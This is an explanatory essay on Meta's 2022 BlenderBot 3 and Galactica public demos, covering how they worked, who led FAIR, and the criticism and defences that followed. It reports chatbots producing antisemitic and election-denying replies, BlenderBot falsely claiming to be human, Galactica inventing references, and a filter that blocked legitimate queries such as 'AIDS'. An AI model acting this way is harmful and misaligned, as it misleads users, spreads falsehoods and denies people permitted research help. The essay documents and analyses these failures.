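# BlenderBot 3 and Galactica: how Meta's AI leaders answered for two public demos in 2022

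## What did Meta release in 2022, and who was responsible for it?

In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, opened two experimental AI systems to the public. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot, went online on 5 August, and Galactica, a system for writing and organising scientific text, followed on 15 November. Both came out of FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory, and drew complaints within days, BlenderBot 3 for offensive and false remarks and Galactica for invented text that read like real science. Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online but took down Galactica's public page within about three days.

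### How such systems produce text

Both systems are language models. A language model is a program that predicts, from the text so far, what comes next; it writes by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. The unit it predicts is the token, which is a word or part of one. (Galactica's designers cut numbers up further and made every digit a token of its own.)

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions improve. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer. A demo, which offers much less, is a public website where people type text and get replies generated on the developer's machines. The developer can close a demo at any time, but people who have already downloaded the weights can still run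 the model.

A base model is one that has had only its initial training, and it can be awkward to use. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) found in *OPT* that when they gave their largest base model an instruction, it tended to write an imaginary dialogue beginning with that instruction instead of carrying it out. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. BlenderBot 3 had been fine-tuned, but Galactica was "a base model", as its research lead Ross Taylor later said in remarks reposted by the blogger Willison (2023).

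A language model, fine-tuned or not, can hallucinate, which means it produces fluent text that is false or invented, such as a reference to a paper that nobody wrote. Galactica's makers knew about this before launch. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) explained in *Galactica* that a model that stores information in its weights may blend separate pieces of it. They thought this blending could also be useful, because it lets a model connect things that a search engine would keep apart.

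### OPT-175B and the case for openness

FAIR had set its pattern for releasing large models in May 2022, with OPT-175B. Meta's researchers built this base model of 175 billion parameters to match GPT-3, which OpenAI sold access to but did not release. Zhang and colleagues objected that outsiders could pay for such a model's replies but could not examine its internals to study why it went wrong. They wrote that the research community as a whole should define risk and harm, and that it needs access to the models to do so.

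They published the training code and a logbook of the training run, down to the hardware failures that forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months. They also had an environmental argument. Training OPT-175B produced an estimated 75 tons of carbon dioxide, against an estimated 500 for GPT-3, and a laboratory that can download a model need not spend that again to reproduce one. (Counting trial runs and downtime, their own figure was about twice as high.)

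Anyone could download the versions of up to 66 billion parameters, but Zhang and colleagues granted access to the full model, OPT-175B, only on request and under a non-commercial licence. It was open to academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories. They called commercial deployment premature and said researchers should measure the model's limitations first. Their own tests support this, since OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM did. They had chosen not to apply any of the known remedies because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3. There is some tension between arguing that the whole community should define the risks and having Meta decide who gets to examine the largest model. Still, granting access under published criteria was a good deal more open than what OpenAI or Google offered at the time.

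Both later systems built on OPT. The large versions of BlenderBot 3 are fine-tuned OPT models, and four OPT authors (Kurt Shuster, Stephen Roller, Moya Chen and Naman Goyal) also co-wrote the BlenderBot 3 paper. The Galactica team trained its model with the OPT project's software and thanked the people who wrote it.

### What BlenderBot 3 added: a demo as an experiment

The OPT paper describes a release of weights, code and notes. With BlenderBot 3, FAIR added a website where members of the public could talk to the model. To justify this, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *BlenderBot 3* that the usual method, paying crowdworkers to hold practice conversations with a chatbot, is expensive to scale up, and that paid workers following instructions may not talk about what ordinary users care about. A public deployment would supply real conversations, which the team planned to strip of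 identifying details and release to other researchers. Meta's launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), described the demo as "also part of the research".

The chatbot replied to each message in several steps. The model first output a yes or no on whether to search the internet, and another on whether to consult its notes from earlier in the conversation. If it was to search, it wrote a query, an ordinary search engine fetched documents, and the model copied out a relevant passage. If it was to consult its notes, it picked one out, for instance that the user has a black cat. It then wrote its reply using the conversation and any passage or note it had selected. Users could mark any reply with a thumbs up or down and give a reason for disliking it.

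Meta advertised the chatbot as one that "improves its skills and safety over time", which could be misread to mean that the model changed while people talked to it. Shuster and colleagues noted that any training on the conversations would happen afterwards, in large batches. The planned improvement therefore depended on collecting enough data, and it would not benefit people using the first version.

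The BlenderBot 3 team followed OPT's approach to releasing weights and were, if anything, slightly stricter. They made the versions with 3 and 30 billion parameters open to all and offered the 175-billion version to researchers on request, because they expected the potential for misuse to grow with a model's size. They released the weights so that other laboratories could reproduce, check and extend the work, whereas the demo was meant to reach people outside the AI field and collect data from them. Reproducibility is therefore no reason to keep a public website running, and taking a website down does not hinder anybody who already has the weights.

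### What Galactica changed

Galactica came from a different group, the team behind Papers with Code, a site linking research papers to their code, which Meta had bought in 2019. The team wanted to help researchers who could no longer keep up with the literature in their fields, and trained the model mostly on scientific papers. Taylor and colleagues imagined it writing literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request, and called this the next interface to scientific knowledge. In a later interview with the researcher Nathan Lambert, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor recalled that the team also had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to build a writing assistant into it.

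The demo was also meant to gather data. A team of seven or eight was trying to keep pace with far larger groups elsewhere. Well after the event, Taylor told Lambert that a public page had looked like a fast way to learn what people would ask. In the paper, the stated reason for releasing the model is that the open machine-learning community could build on it.

Anyone could download Galactica's weights. The team's page on PyPI, a public library of Python code, offered all five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. The paper's phrase "open source" is a little generous, because the licence ruled out commercial use. The largest Galactica was nearly twice the size of the largest OPT model that anyone could download, and four times the size of the largest such BlenderBot 3. The model card (Meta AI, 2022), a standard description that accompanies the weights, listed researchers studying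 language models for science as the main intended users, but nothing in the release restricted it to them.

| | BlenderBot 3 | Galactica |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5 August 2022 | 15 November 2022 |
| Largest version | 175 billion parameters | 120 billion parameters |
| Purpose | Open-ended conversation, and research on learning from users | Organising and writing scientific text |
| Who could use the demo | Adults in the United States who accepted the terms | Visitors to the project's website, free of charge |
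| Who could get the weights | Anyone for the 3 and 30 billion versions; researchers on request for the largest | Anyone, in all five sizes, for non-commercial use |
| What became of the demo | Meta kept it online after the complaints | Meta withdrew it within about three days |

Galactica's weights stayed online after its demo closed. The change log at Hugging Face (2022), the site that hosted them, records that on 18 November a member of its staff switched off the box for trying out the model. The page stayed up, and people were still editing it in December.

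### Who was in charge

The best-known name at FAIR was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He had founded the laboratory and directed it for five years, but no longer ran it in 2022. SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook as new AI boss joins* (2018) reported that LeCun became Facebook's chief AI scientist in January 2018, while Jérôme Pesenti, who had helped lead the development of IBM's Watson system, took over the laboratory and the company's applied AI work. LeCun remained chief AI scientist until he left Meta in late 2025.

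Pesenti's departure led to a reorganisation two months before Meta released BlenderBot 3. On 2 June 2022 Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, announced in a post from Meta (2022) that FAIR would move into the research arm of Reality Labs, the division that made the company's virtual-reality headsets. He named Joelle Pineau, Antoine Bordes and LeCun as FAIR's leaders. Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, would also lead a new group reviewing progress in AI across the company.

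The announcement did not specify how the three divided the work, and published accounts differ. The Decoder reported that LeCun would continue to lead FAIR and would manage the team with Pineau and Bordes. According to LeCun, in a rough translation in TechLife's *Meta AI's Strategic Transformation*, Pineau and Bordes managed the laboratory's actual work while he helped set its strategy. His account deserves more weight because he was one of the three and because it fits with what he had given up in 2018.

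According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), Pineau directed the division from 2023, but a note that Pineau added to the BlenderBot 3 launch post on 8 August 2022 is signed "Managing Director of Fundamental AI Research at Meta". Perhaps 2023 is when Pineau stopped sharing the job with Bordes. Pineau held a managing post at FAIR when both demos went up.

Pineau was also the first author of a 2021 report on making machine-learning research reproducible, which the BlenderBot 3 team cited when explaining why it was releasing the model's weights.

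The people who built the systems worked below these managers. Kurt Shuster is the first of 18 authors on the BlenderBot 3 paper, and Jason Weston is the last, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. They thanked a colleague, Emily Dinan, for advice on release and safety, but did not thank any managers. On Galactica, Taylor was research lead and the first of nine authors. The last was Robert Stojnic, who had founded Papers with Code with Taylor and had earlier been one of Wikipedia's original developers. In their acknowledgements, the Galactica team thanked managers Bordes, Laurens van der Maaten and Pineau "for leadership support, and belief in this project", but did not mention LeCun.

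Neither team's acknowledgements show who agreed to put its demo on the public internet. Someone above the teams probably had a say. Taylor told Lambert that Papers with Code had once hoped to host other people's models, but that Meta's leadership had resisted for fear of legal risk. Pineau and Bordes were the managers with direct authority over both projects, and they reported to the heads of Reality Labs. LeCun had great influence over FAIR's direction and a large public following, but by his own account he did not manage the people who built either system.

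## What went wrong with BlenderBot 3, and why did Joelle Pineau keep it online?

### How the chatbot wrote and checked a reply

One language model handled every step of a BlenderBot 3 reply except the internet search itself, from deciding whether to search to writing the answer. It ran several times for each reply, and a short code in its input set the task for each run. Shuster and colleagues had it copy passages from search results rather than summarise them, to leave less room for invented facts. If it used neither the internet nor its notes, it based the reply on a name or topic from the conversation.

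The software then checked the reply before the user saw it. A separate model, the safety classifier, labelled it safe or unsafe, and the software checked it against a list of risky keywords. If either check flagged the reply, BlenderBot 3 changed the subject instead.

The same two checks ran on whatever the user typed. Messages about self-harm or covid got prewritten answers. The classifier was trained to recognize unsafe text using Wikipedia comments and text written by paid workers. The previous version, BlenderBot 2, had no such filter in this role and was itself trained to avoid unsafe replies. The team switched because the filter did better on safety in their tests and kept the conversation just as engaging.

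Changing the subject also made the chatbot duller, and Meta conceded at launch that avoiding sensitive topics could make replies seem off-topic. LeCun later thought the team had been too cautious. Tiku (2023), in the Washington Post article *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, quoted him as saying that BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". He gave the example of it changing the subject when users asked about religion.

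The demo's users, all adults in the United States, also had to tick a box before using it. According to Input's *Meta stands by its occasionally racist chatbot*, they accepted that the bot was "likely to make untrue or offensive statements" and promised to report any they saw and not to provoke them on purpose.

### The first weekend

The safeguards failed to block many offensive or false replies. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) described screenshots posted by Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter. In one, the chatbot called Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich". In others, it claimed that Donald Trump was still president. Horwitz's tweet, preserved in *Incident 278* of the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, told Facebook's researchers to rein in their "Facebook-hating, election denying chatbot". *It didn’t take long for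 Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* (Thorbecke, 2022) reported that the chatbot told CNN's reporter there was "definitely a lot of evidence" that the election was stolen, and claimed in another reply to be human.

Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, also mentioned a claim that American rabbis had advocated a "final solution" in 1940. He collected the chatbot's descriptions of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, which ranged from "great and a very smart man" to "too creepy and manipulative". Such contradictions are to be expected from a program that continues whatever conversation it is in, since a user's wording can change how it describes Zuckerberg.

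Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at New York University, told CNN that his one message to people was "don't take these things seriously", because such systems do not understand the world they talk about. He guessed that the mistake about Trump came from training text written while Trump was president. The search step could also have caused it, since Shuster and colleagues had found that the chatbot tended to copy from search results even when they were out of date. Users could check whether this had happened in a given case by clicking on the reply to see the search behind it. The remark about Jews contains no abusive word, which may be why neither check stopped it.

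Meta's researchers had some warning. Before adding the classifier and the keyword list, they tested the model on four kinds of messages and counted the replies that at least one of three automatic tools flagged as unsafe.

| Messages given to the raw model | First BlenderBot: replies flagged | BlenderBot 3, largest version: replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Everyday messages, with real-world noise | 15.6% | 4.4% |
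| Unsafe, but not meant to provoke | 26.1% | 21.7% |
| Unsafe and meant to provoke | 16.1% | 27.8% |

The new model was safer than the first BlenderBot unless someone tried to provoke it, in which case it was much less safe. In a separate test with hateful statements, a classifier judged 42.6% of its replies offensive, against 6.5% for the first BlenderBot. Neither test predicts how often the public would see such replies, because the public version had the filter. But both show how much safety depended on the filter, and Shuster and colleagues printed examples of conversations that had got past it.

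BlenderBot 3 looked better in a small trial before launch, when Meta recruited users through advertisements and few of them tried to provoke it. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported that after launch many people steered the chatbot towards divisive politics, or towards Facebook and Zuckerberg. They thought that press coverage and social media had contributed to this.

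### Pineau's defence

Pineau answered on Monday 8 August, in a note added to Meta's launch post. She said Meta had warned of offensive language when it opened the demo. She called some of the replies "painful" to see, but argued that public demos were important for building robust conversational AI and for closing the gap between research systems and usable products. She gave figures as evidence that bad replies were rare. She also repeated FAIR's case for open research, added that inviting a wide range of people to take part is the best way to make progress, and ended with the conditions that users had accepted. She did not discuss closing the demo.

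The advance warning is the weakest part of this defense, because predicting a harm is not a reason to let it continue. The warning also left some people out. Users who ticked the box had accepted the risk of reading something offensive, but Jewish people who saw the screenshots on Twitter had not.

Her claim that researchers need the public is much stronger, and the pre-launch trial is good evidence for it. Participants hardly provoked the chatbot, so the team could not have learned from them how it would handle provocation. It is less clear that the team needed a site open to every American adult. Meta could have recruited a few thousand people and asked them to be difficult, although Shuster and colleagues doubted that people following instructions behave like ordinary users.

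In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users taught it inflammatory phrases, and Microsoft shut it down after sixteen hours and apologised, as Input recalled. Meyer contrasted that "swift yanking" with Meta's view that such failures help to train the system, and thought Meta's position was fair enough.

A technical difference between BlenderBot 3 and Tay supports Pineau's decision. Tay was supposed to learn from its users in real time, and it posted in public, so a few people's abuse could affect what everybody else saw. BlenderBot 3's weights did not change while people talked to it, so a user could provoke it in one conversation without affecting anyone else's. Keeping it online that week therefore left the model unchanged, whereas it might have made Tay worse. For later training, the team planned to discount users who misbehaved repeatedly. In a test where half the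 users were trolls, the best method of this kind cut the trained model's error rate from 31% to 12%.

### How rare were the bad replies?

Pineau reported that Meta had collected 70,000 conversations. She wrote that 25% of participants had given feedback on 260,000 of the chatbot's messages, flagging 0.11% as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. At that rate, users flagged about 286 messages as inappropriate.

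It is unclear which messages the 260,000 includes. Over 70,000 conversations, it would average fewer than four messages each, whereas the data Meta later analysed had about twelve. Perhaps she counted only messages to people who had given some feedback. Either way, the total included unrated messages as unflagged.

That matters because about 95% of the chatbot's messages received no feedback between launch and 17 November 2022, and only 31% of users gave any, according to Xu and colleagues. For *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) watched 40 people use a version of the chatbot and interviewed them afterwards. One participant reported being "into" the chat and not wanting to evaluate it until it was over. A person who has coaxed out a slur, or who agrees with it, has even less reason to report it. False claims about the election may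 also be missing from the 0.11%, since the feedback menu had a separate option for nonsensical or incorrect replies.

Paid raters give a better idea of the true rate. Xu and colleagues had three people judge each message in a sample and took the majority view. The raters found 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, while users had flagged only 0.10% of all messages, so users left most of the bad replies unflagged. Of the messages users had marked inappropriate, the raters judged 46% to be good.

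The team then split the conversations by how often the safety classifier had flagged messages in them, a division they admitted was rather arbitrary. Raters found 2.4% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate in the more hostile group, which made up about 30% of conversations, and 0.59% in the ordinary group. Provocation clearly made the chatbot's behavior worse, but it does not explain all the inappropriate messages. At about twelve replies per conversation, roughly one ordinary conversation in fifteen would contain an inappropriate reply if such replies were evenly spread.

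Pineau could not have had these numbers in August 2022, and even 1.1% is a small share for an experimental system that carried a warning. But her figure measured how often people complained, which was about a tenth of the rate the raters later found.

The figure from the trial before launch was no more reliable. Users had flagged 0.16% of 9,197 messages from the largest model, or about 15. The drop from 0.16% to 0.11% is not good evidence of progress, because nobody had retrained the model in between, the two groups of users behaved differently, and with only 15 cases the difference could easily be chance.

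### Did the data pay off?

Meta had promised to improve the chatbot with the data it collected, and in June 2023 the team published the result, BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues worked with 227,637 conversations. They first trained a classifier to predict whether a person would call a reply good or bad, using the users' thumbs up and down, about 23,000 judgements from paid raters, and older safety data. The classifier then labelled the replies that nobody had rated. Finally, they fine-tuned the chatbot with a method called Cringe loss, which makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely.

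They compared several training methods on the version with 3 billion parameters, scoring each by the share of replies that their classifier rated good. The original model scored 83.3%. Further training on existing public datasets did not help (82.9%), and training directly on users' thumbs ratings helped only slightly (85.1%). When they used a classifier trained on those ratings to label all the replies, the score rose to 89.5%, and adding the paid raters' judgements and the safety data brought it to 90.4%. A second round of training raised it to 94.5%. These scores may overstate the improvement, since they used much the same classifier to select the training examples and score the results. Still, the scores are about the best support there is for Pineau's argument: the model learned something from conversations with the public that it had not learned from the existing datasets.

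For the full-size model, human raters compared replies in 213 conversations that had been harmless up to that point. They called 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The team also ran a trial on the public site, covering only 957 conversations. Visitors liked 3.47% of the new model's messages, compared with 2.12% for the old one, and disliked 1.40%, compared with 1.63%.

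Training the original small model on good and bad replies did not make it safer in the most hostile conversations, where its share of safe replies fell slightly, from 64.2% to 59.8%. The team raised this to 99.6% by returning to an approach it had dropped after BlenderBot 2, which was to train the model itself to change the subject when a conversation turned unsafe, and not to do so needlessly. The original safety filter also worked poorly on real users' conversations. On a scale where 100 means catching every unsafe message without false alarms, it scored 51 on messages from the demo, against 80 or more on the older test sets. The comparison is a little unfair, because any unsafe reply that reached a user was one the filter had already missed. After retraining on the demo's data, the filter scored 98.

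Meta also kept its promise to share the conversations. Xu and colleagues released more than 353,000 of them, with about 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They included only users who had agreed to share their data, and they removed identifying details. They believed it was the first public collection of its kind. Meta had said in 2022 that it would also publish updated models, but their list of releases did not include weights for BlenderBot 3x.

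By these measures, the demo produced what Pineau said it would, though ten months later and with a lot of paid help. The released data include conversations from after 17 November 2022, so the demo was still running after that date. Xu and colleagues don't say when or why it closed.

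## Why was Galactica's demo withdrawn, and how did Yann LeCun respond?

### What Galactica learned from, and what Meta promised

Galactica was trained on a much narrower body of text than most language models of its time. Taylor and colleagues collected 106 billion tokens, with 83% from scientific papers, most of the rest from code and reference works, and only 1% from the general web. GPT-3 and PaLM had each been trained on at least 300 billion tokens, and the team wanted to know whether careful selection could make up for having less text. On some tests it did. The largest Galactica model correctly wrote out 68.2% of 434 well-known equations, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3.

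They also included examples of tasks such as question answering and summarising in the initial training, so that people could use the base model without fine-tuning it. Unlike BlenderBot 3, Galactica could not use a search engine. The team wanted to see how well the model could perform using only its weights, though they thought there was a strong case for adding search later.

The demo's website described an ambitious mission to "organize science", and visitors could use the model to explore the literature and ask scientific questions. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna read out the website's text on their podcast a week after the launch (*Stochastic Parrot Galactica*, 2022). The launch post from Papers with Code, quoted in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), added that the model could "generate Wiki articles" and solve maths problems. LeCun went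 further on launch day, writing that a user could type in some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", as Will Douglas Heaven reported in MIT Technology Review, in an article preserved by the AI Incident Database.

The site also had a limitations notice warning that language models can hallucinate and are "often confident but wrong", even when trained on good data. According to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*, every piece of output carried a further warning that it might be unreliable. Meta had disclosed the problem to anyone who read the page carefully, but the warnings fit poorly with the invitation to ask scientific questions, because they told readers to distrust the answers without helping them find the false parts.

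### How the model invented references

Galactica wrote references the same way it wrote everything else, by predicting the next token. In the training text, the team had put special markers around each reference, which gave the paper's title and an author's surname. The model learned to follow an opening marker with a likely title for the preceding sentence and then a likely surname. Nothing in this process required the paper to exist. The format may also explain why so many of the invented papers were attributed to real scientists.

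The team had tried identifying papers by alphanumeric codes instead of titles. Titles gave more accurate citations but led the smaller models to invent more. Taylor and colleagues chose titles and noted the trade-off.

Taylor told Lambert that the team had turned the demo's temperature up to 0.7, which improved the prose but made the citations worse. Temperature controls how often the program picks something other than the most likely next token. The model gives each possible token a probability, and the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and at 0 the program always picks it.

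Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the model has three options for the next word of a title, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.7, these become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. If the title takes three such choices in a row, the chance that the model picks the most likely word every time is only about 33% (0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69), compared with 100% at temperature 0. An unexpected word often does no harm in ordinary prose and can make it less repetitive, but changing one word of a title usually produces the title of a paper that doesn't exist.

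Taylor thought this setting was why people concluded that generated citations didn't work. It can't be the whole explanation, because the most likely title is often wrong too. The team's own tests show how often the largest model named the right paper, compared with the best of three conventional search methods.

| What the model had to cite | Number of cases | Galactica | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
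| The paper that introduced a machine-learning method or dataset | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| The paper that introduced a concept from another field | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| The reference at a given point in a real paper | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Taylor and colleagues took these results as evidence that language models could become a valuable way to explore the literature. Comparing Galactica with search engines on accuracy makes it look somewhat better than it is, because an accuracy score counts all mistakes as equal. A search engine's wrong result is still a real paper, and the user can see what it is about, whereas Galactica may cite a paper that doesn't exist, which is much worse for a scientist.

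The team also ran TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions on subjects such as health and law. The largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time, which was better than OPT-175B's 21% but still low, as the team acknowledged. The result suggested that cleaner training text alone would not make a model truthful.

In the paper's section on limitations, the team did not mention that Galactica invents text. They discussed the journals they could not use, the model's preference for much-cited papers, its patchy general knowledge and its lack of information about the three-dimensional shape of molecules. They came closest to addressing invented text under future work, where they wrote that a layer for verifying output is "critical for production applications". They were franker in the model card, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, which describes the model as "often prone to hallucination", especially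 on less-cited concepts, and cautions against production use without safeguards. So the team knew that Galactica was not ready to be a product, but they evidently thought that a public demo did not need the same protection.

### From 15 to 17 November

Failures began to appear on the first day. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked for a wiki article on experiments to determine the gravitational constant. *Experiment with GALACTICA* (Davis, 2022) records that the model instead generated an article about Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested general relativity, which included a warning not to confuse the satellite with Gravity Probe B. The article also dated the physicist Leonard Schiff's doctorate to 1962 instead of 1937.

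Davis then asked about the transit of Venus, when the planet passes in front of the Sun. The article opened with a correct definition but then listed dozens of supposed transits, many in consecutive years. Davis pointed out that there are at most two in a century. The article also gave the last known transit as 1882, above a caption about the one in 2004.

Mathematicians who use Lean, a program for checking proofs, shared similar results in an archived Lean community chat. One of them asked about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a difficult modern theorem in Lean, and got an article about an Xbox game with an alien hero named Rex. He also asked for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ when p is greater than 2. Galactica wrote a tidy formal statement that if p divides aᵖ + bᵖ − cᵖ, then p divides a, b or c. This is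 a different claim, and it is false. If p = 3, a = 1, b = 1 and c = 2, the expression equals −6, which is divisible by 3, but none of a, b and c is. Someone who doesn't know the subject could easily mistake Galactica's statement for the real theorem.

Other people were plainly trying to get something absurd. Galactica produced a history of bears in space, which Marcus publicised on his blog. *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality* (JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues, 2022), an article in Wikipedia's in-house newspaper, the Signpost, described a user who had Galactica write papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass. One claimed that glass supplies silicon for healthy bones, and another reviewed studies in which pigs supposedly thrived on it. The same user got articles on the benefits of antisemitism. When the Signpost's volunteer writers made a simple request, for an article about their newspaper,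 they got fluent prose that wrongly claimed the newspaper had started out in print.

The demo had a content filter, but it blocked legitimate research topics. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* reported that the computer scientist Willie Agnew got no results for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS", all subjects of serious research. Users saw a message that their query had not passed the filter and a reminder that this was a scientific model. A filter that reacts to sensitive words also cannot recognise an invented clinical finding.

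Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, about two days after the launch, though most accounts say it lasted three days. Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback, said it had "paused the demo for now", and added that the models were still available to researchers. LeCun shared the notice and wrote that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

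When MIT Technology Review asked Meta why it had removed the demo, the company pointed to the notice, which gave no reason beyond the feedback. LeCun gave one soon afterwards, in the comments on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman. He wrote that the Papers with Code team had been "so distraught by the reaction" that they decided to take the demo down themselves, and that neither the public-relations staff nor FAIR's management had made the decision. The model's weights stayed online, which fits his account, since Meta would presumably have removed them too if it had concluded that the model was dangerous. Leaving them online would fit equally well with Meta wanting the bad publicity to stop.

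### What the critics objected to

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, tested Galactica on subjects he knew. In every case, he wrote, the output was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He worried mainly about the scientific literature. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he argued that researchers would use the text in real submissions, reviewers would struggle to spot the errors, and later papers would spread the mistakes by citing the false references. For example, Galactica had credited invented work to two real researchers, Alldieck and Pumarola, who would "get citations for papers they didn't write". Black did not think a warning on the website would prevent this, because the warning would not travel with the text.

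Black's argument is hard to dismiss because it holds even if authors are only careless or rushed, not dishonest. But it does depend on them failing to check. An author who took a minute or so to look up each reference would catch the invented papers, though not a subtle error in the prose.

Marcus worried more about people using such text to deceive. In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, he predicted that high-school students would use Galactica to fool their teachers, and complained that it mixed truth and falsehood too finely for readers to separate them. He estimated that 85% of an article it wrote about him was untrue, and said a decent system would have checked the facts online. He also thought that the model, if nobody stopped it, could be the "tipping point" for a huge increase in misinformation. He had less evidence for this much bigger claim. The Decoder pointed out that comparably powerful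 language models were already freely available and that the expected flood of fake news did not seem to have arrived. If so, it isn't clear why Galactica in particular should have been the tipping point.

Bender objected to the whole idea of the project. She argued that a language model has information only about which words tend to occur together, so measuring its accuracy amounts to counting how often invented text happens to match the world. Bender and Hanna thought Meta had confused the form of research papers with their content. Galactica's scores on equations suggest that a model can learn a good deal of correct science from word patterns, but Bender and Hanna were right that the training did not reward truth as such. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, made the same technical point more sympathetically, saying that a model can make up facts and still do well at predicting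 text.

### LeCun's replies

LeCun mainly argued that people had misunderstood what Galactica was for. He said it was a demo, not a finished product, and did not replace a scientist's own thinking. "This tool is to paper writing as driving assistance is to driving", he wrote in a post quoted by Dataconomy. The comparison implies that the author, like the driver, stays responsible for the result. He said Galactica would not write papers automatically but would "greatly reduce your cognitive load".

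A professor who tried the demo while it was online had seen LeCun recommend it in those words, according to jilltxt's *Generating research papers reveals our cliches*, so the driving comparison wasn't simply a retreat in response to criticism. The Galactica team had also used the model in roughly this way, to suggest missing citations for their own paper and to help write its abstract and conclusion. They knew the subject and could reject bad suggestions. But LeCun had also said in his launch-day post that Galactica would generate a paper with relevant references. That is hard to reconcile with the driving comparison, and critics who took the post literally were not misrepresenting him.

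LeCun responded to the fear of fake papers by saying that real articles would contain new and interesting science, including those written with Galactica's help. That may be true, but it doesn't address Black's worry about false statements and references inside otherwise real articles.

LeCun also blamed the critics. He linked approvingly to a post which told Marcus that people like him had "abused the model and misrepresented it" and so deprived everyone of a useful demo. Gelman (2022), in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work he hypes*, found this attitude ridiculous. He pointed out that Meta had decided to remove the demo, and that Marcus had no duty to keep quiet so that the company would leave it up. Gelman thought the official notice was far more reasonable because it thanked people for their feedback rather than blaming them. But he also thought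 language models were impressive, wished Meta would restore the demo, and allowed that LeCun might just have had a bad day.

LeCun responded in the comments. He now described Galactica as a "super predictive keyboard" and said the team had put it online so that people could "try it out, find weaknesses, and give feedback". Gelman asked how, in that case, anyone could abuse it. LeCun answered that many critics had prompted it about the benefits of antisemitism or eating crushed glass and then declared it a danger to society. He compared this to wanting to ban kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. Gelman replied that such prompts seemed to him a legitimate way to find weaknesses.

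The knife comparison partly answers the crushed-glass examples, where the user had asked for nonsense, though Gelman noted that other people might really want to produce antisemitic articles in bulk. It doesn't answer the results from Davis and the Lean mathematicians. They used Galactica as the team had advertised, to write an encyclopedia article or a piece of scientific code, and what it produced was false.

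LeCun made a stronger case about how people had treated his colleagues, whom he felt he had to defend. He said that most critics had never tried Galactica, and that some had accused its makers of acting unethically or in bad faith. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Ng also asked for less vitriol and praised the team for responding quickly. He suspected that distrust of Meta had made the reaction worse, since Stability AI, a much smaller company, had released an image generator with few safeguards and faced little criticism. Ng did not think this double standard was necessarily unfair, because a large company can reach far more people with a new product.

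Ng still wished the team had assessed the benefits and harms more thoroughly before opening the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. FAIR had learned little from a small trial about how BlenderBot 3 would respond to provocation, but that would have mattered less for Galactica. A few dozen scientists asking about their own fields would probably have found the false biographies and invented references within a day, as Davis and Black did, and the team would also have collected some of the real scientific questions it wanted.

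## How did Pineau, LeCun and Taylor later explain what happened to Galactica?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 13 days after Galactica's demo closed. Like Galactica, ChatGPT stated falsehoods confidently, but VentureBeat reported that it gained an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. Taylor, Pineau and LeCun have since given conflicting explanations of what went wrong with Galactica, and even of why the demo came down.

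### Taylor: a small team that took a big risk

Taylor was the most willing of the three to admit fault. In the remarks that Willison reposted in November 2023, he wrote that eight people had built Galactica, while other language-model teams were about ten times larger. He said his team was overstretched, "lost situational awareness" and released a demo of a base model "without checks". They had known what critics might say, he wrote, but "lost sight of the obvious" under the workload.

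"Without checks" is slightly too harsh, since the demo had a content filter and, by Taylor's count, four disclaimers about hallucination. He may have meant that nobody had tested the demo the way strangers would use it. He said the team had assumed good faith and expected that they would share the model "warts and all" and people would see what it could do.

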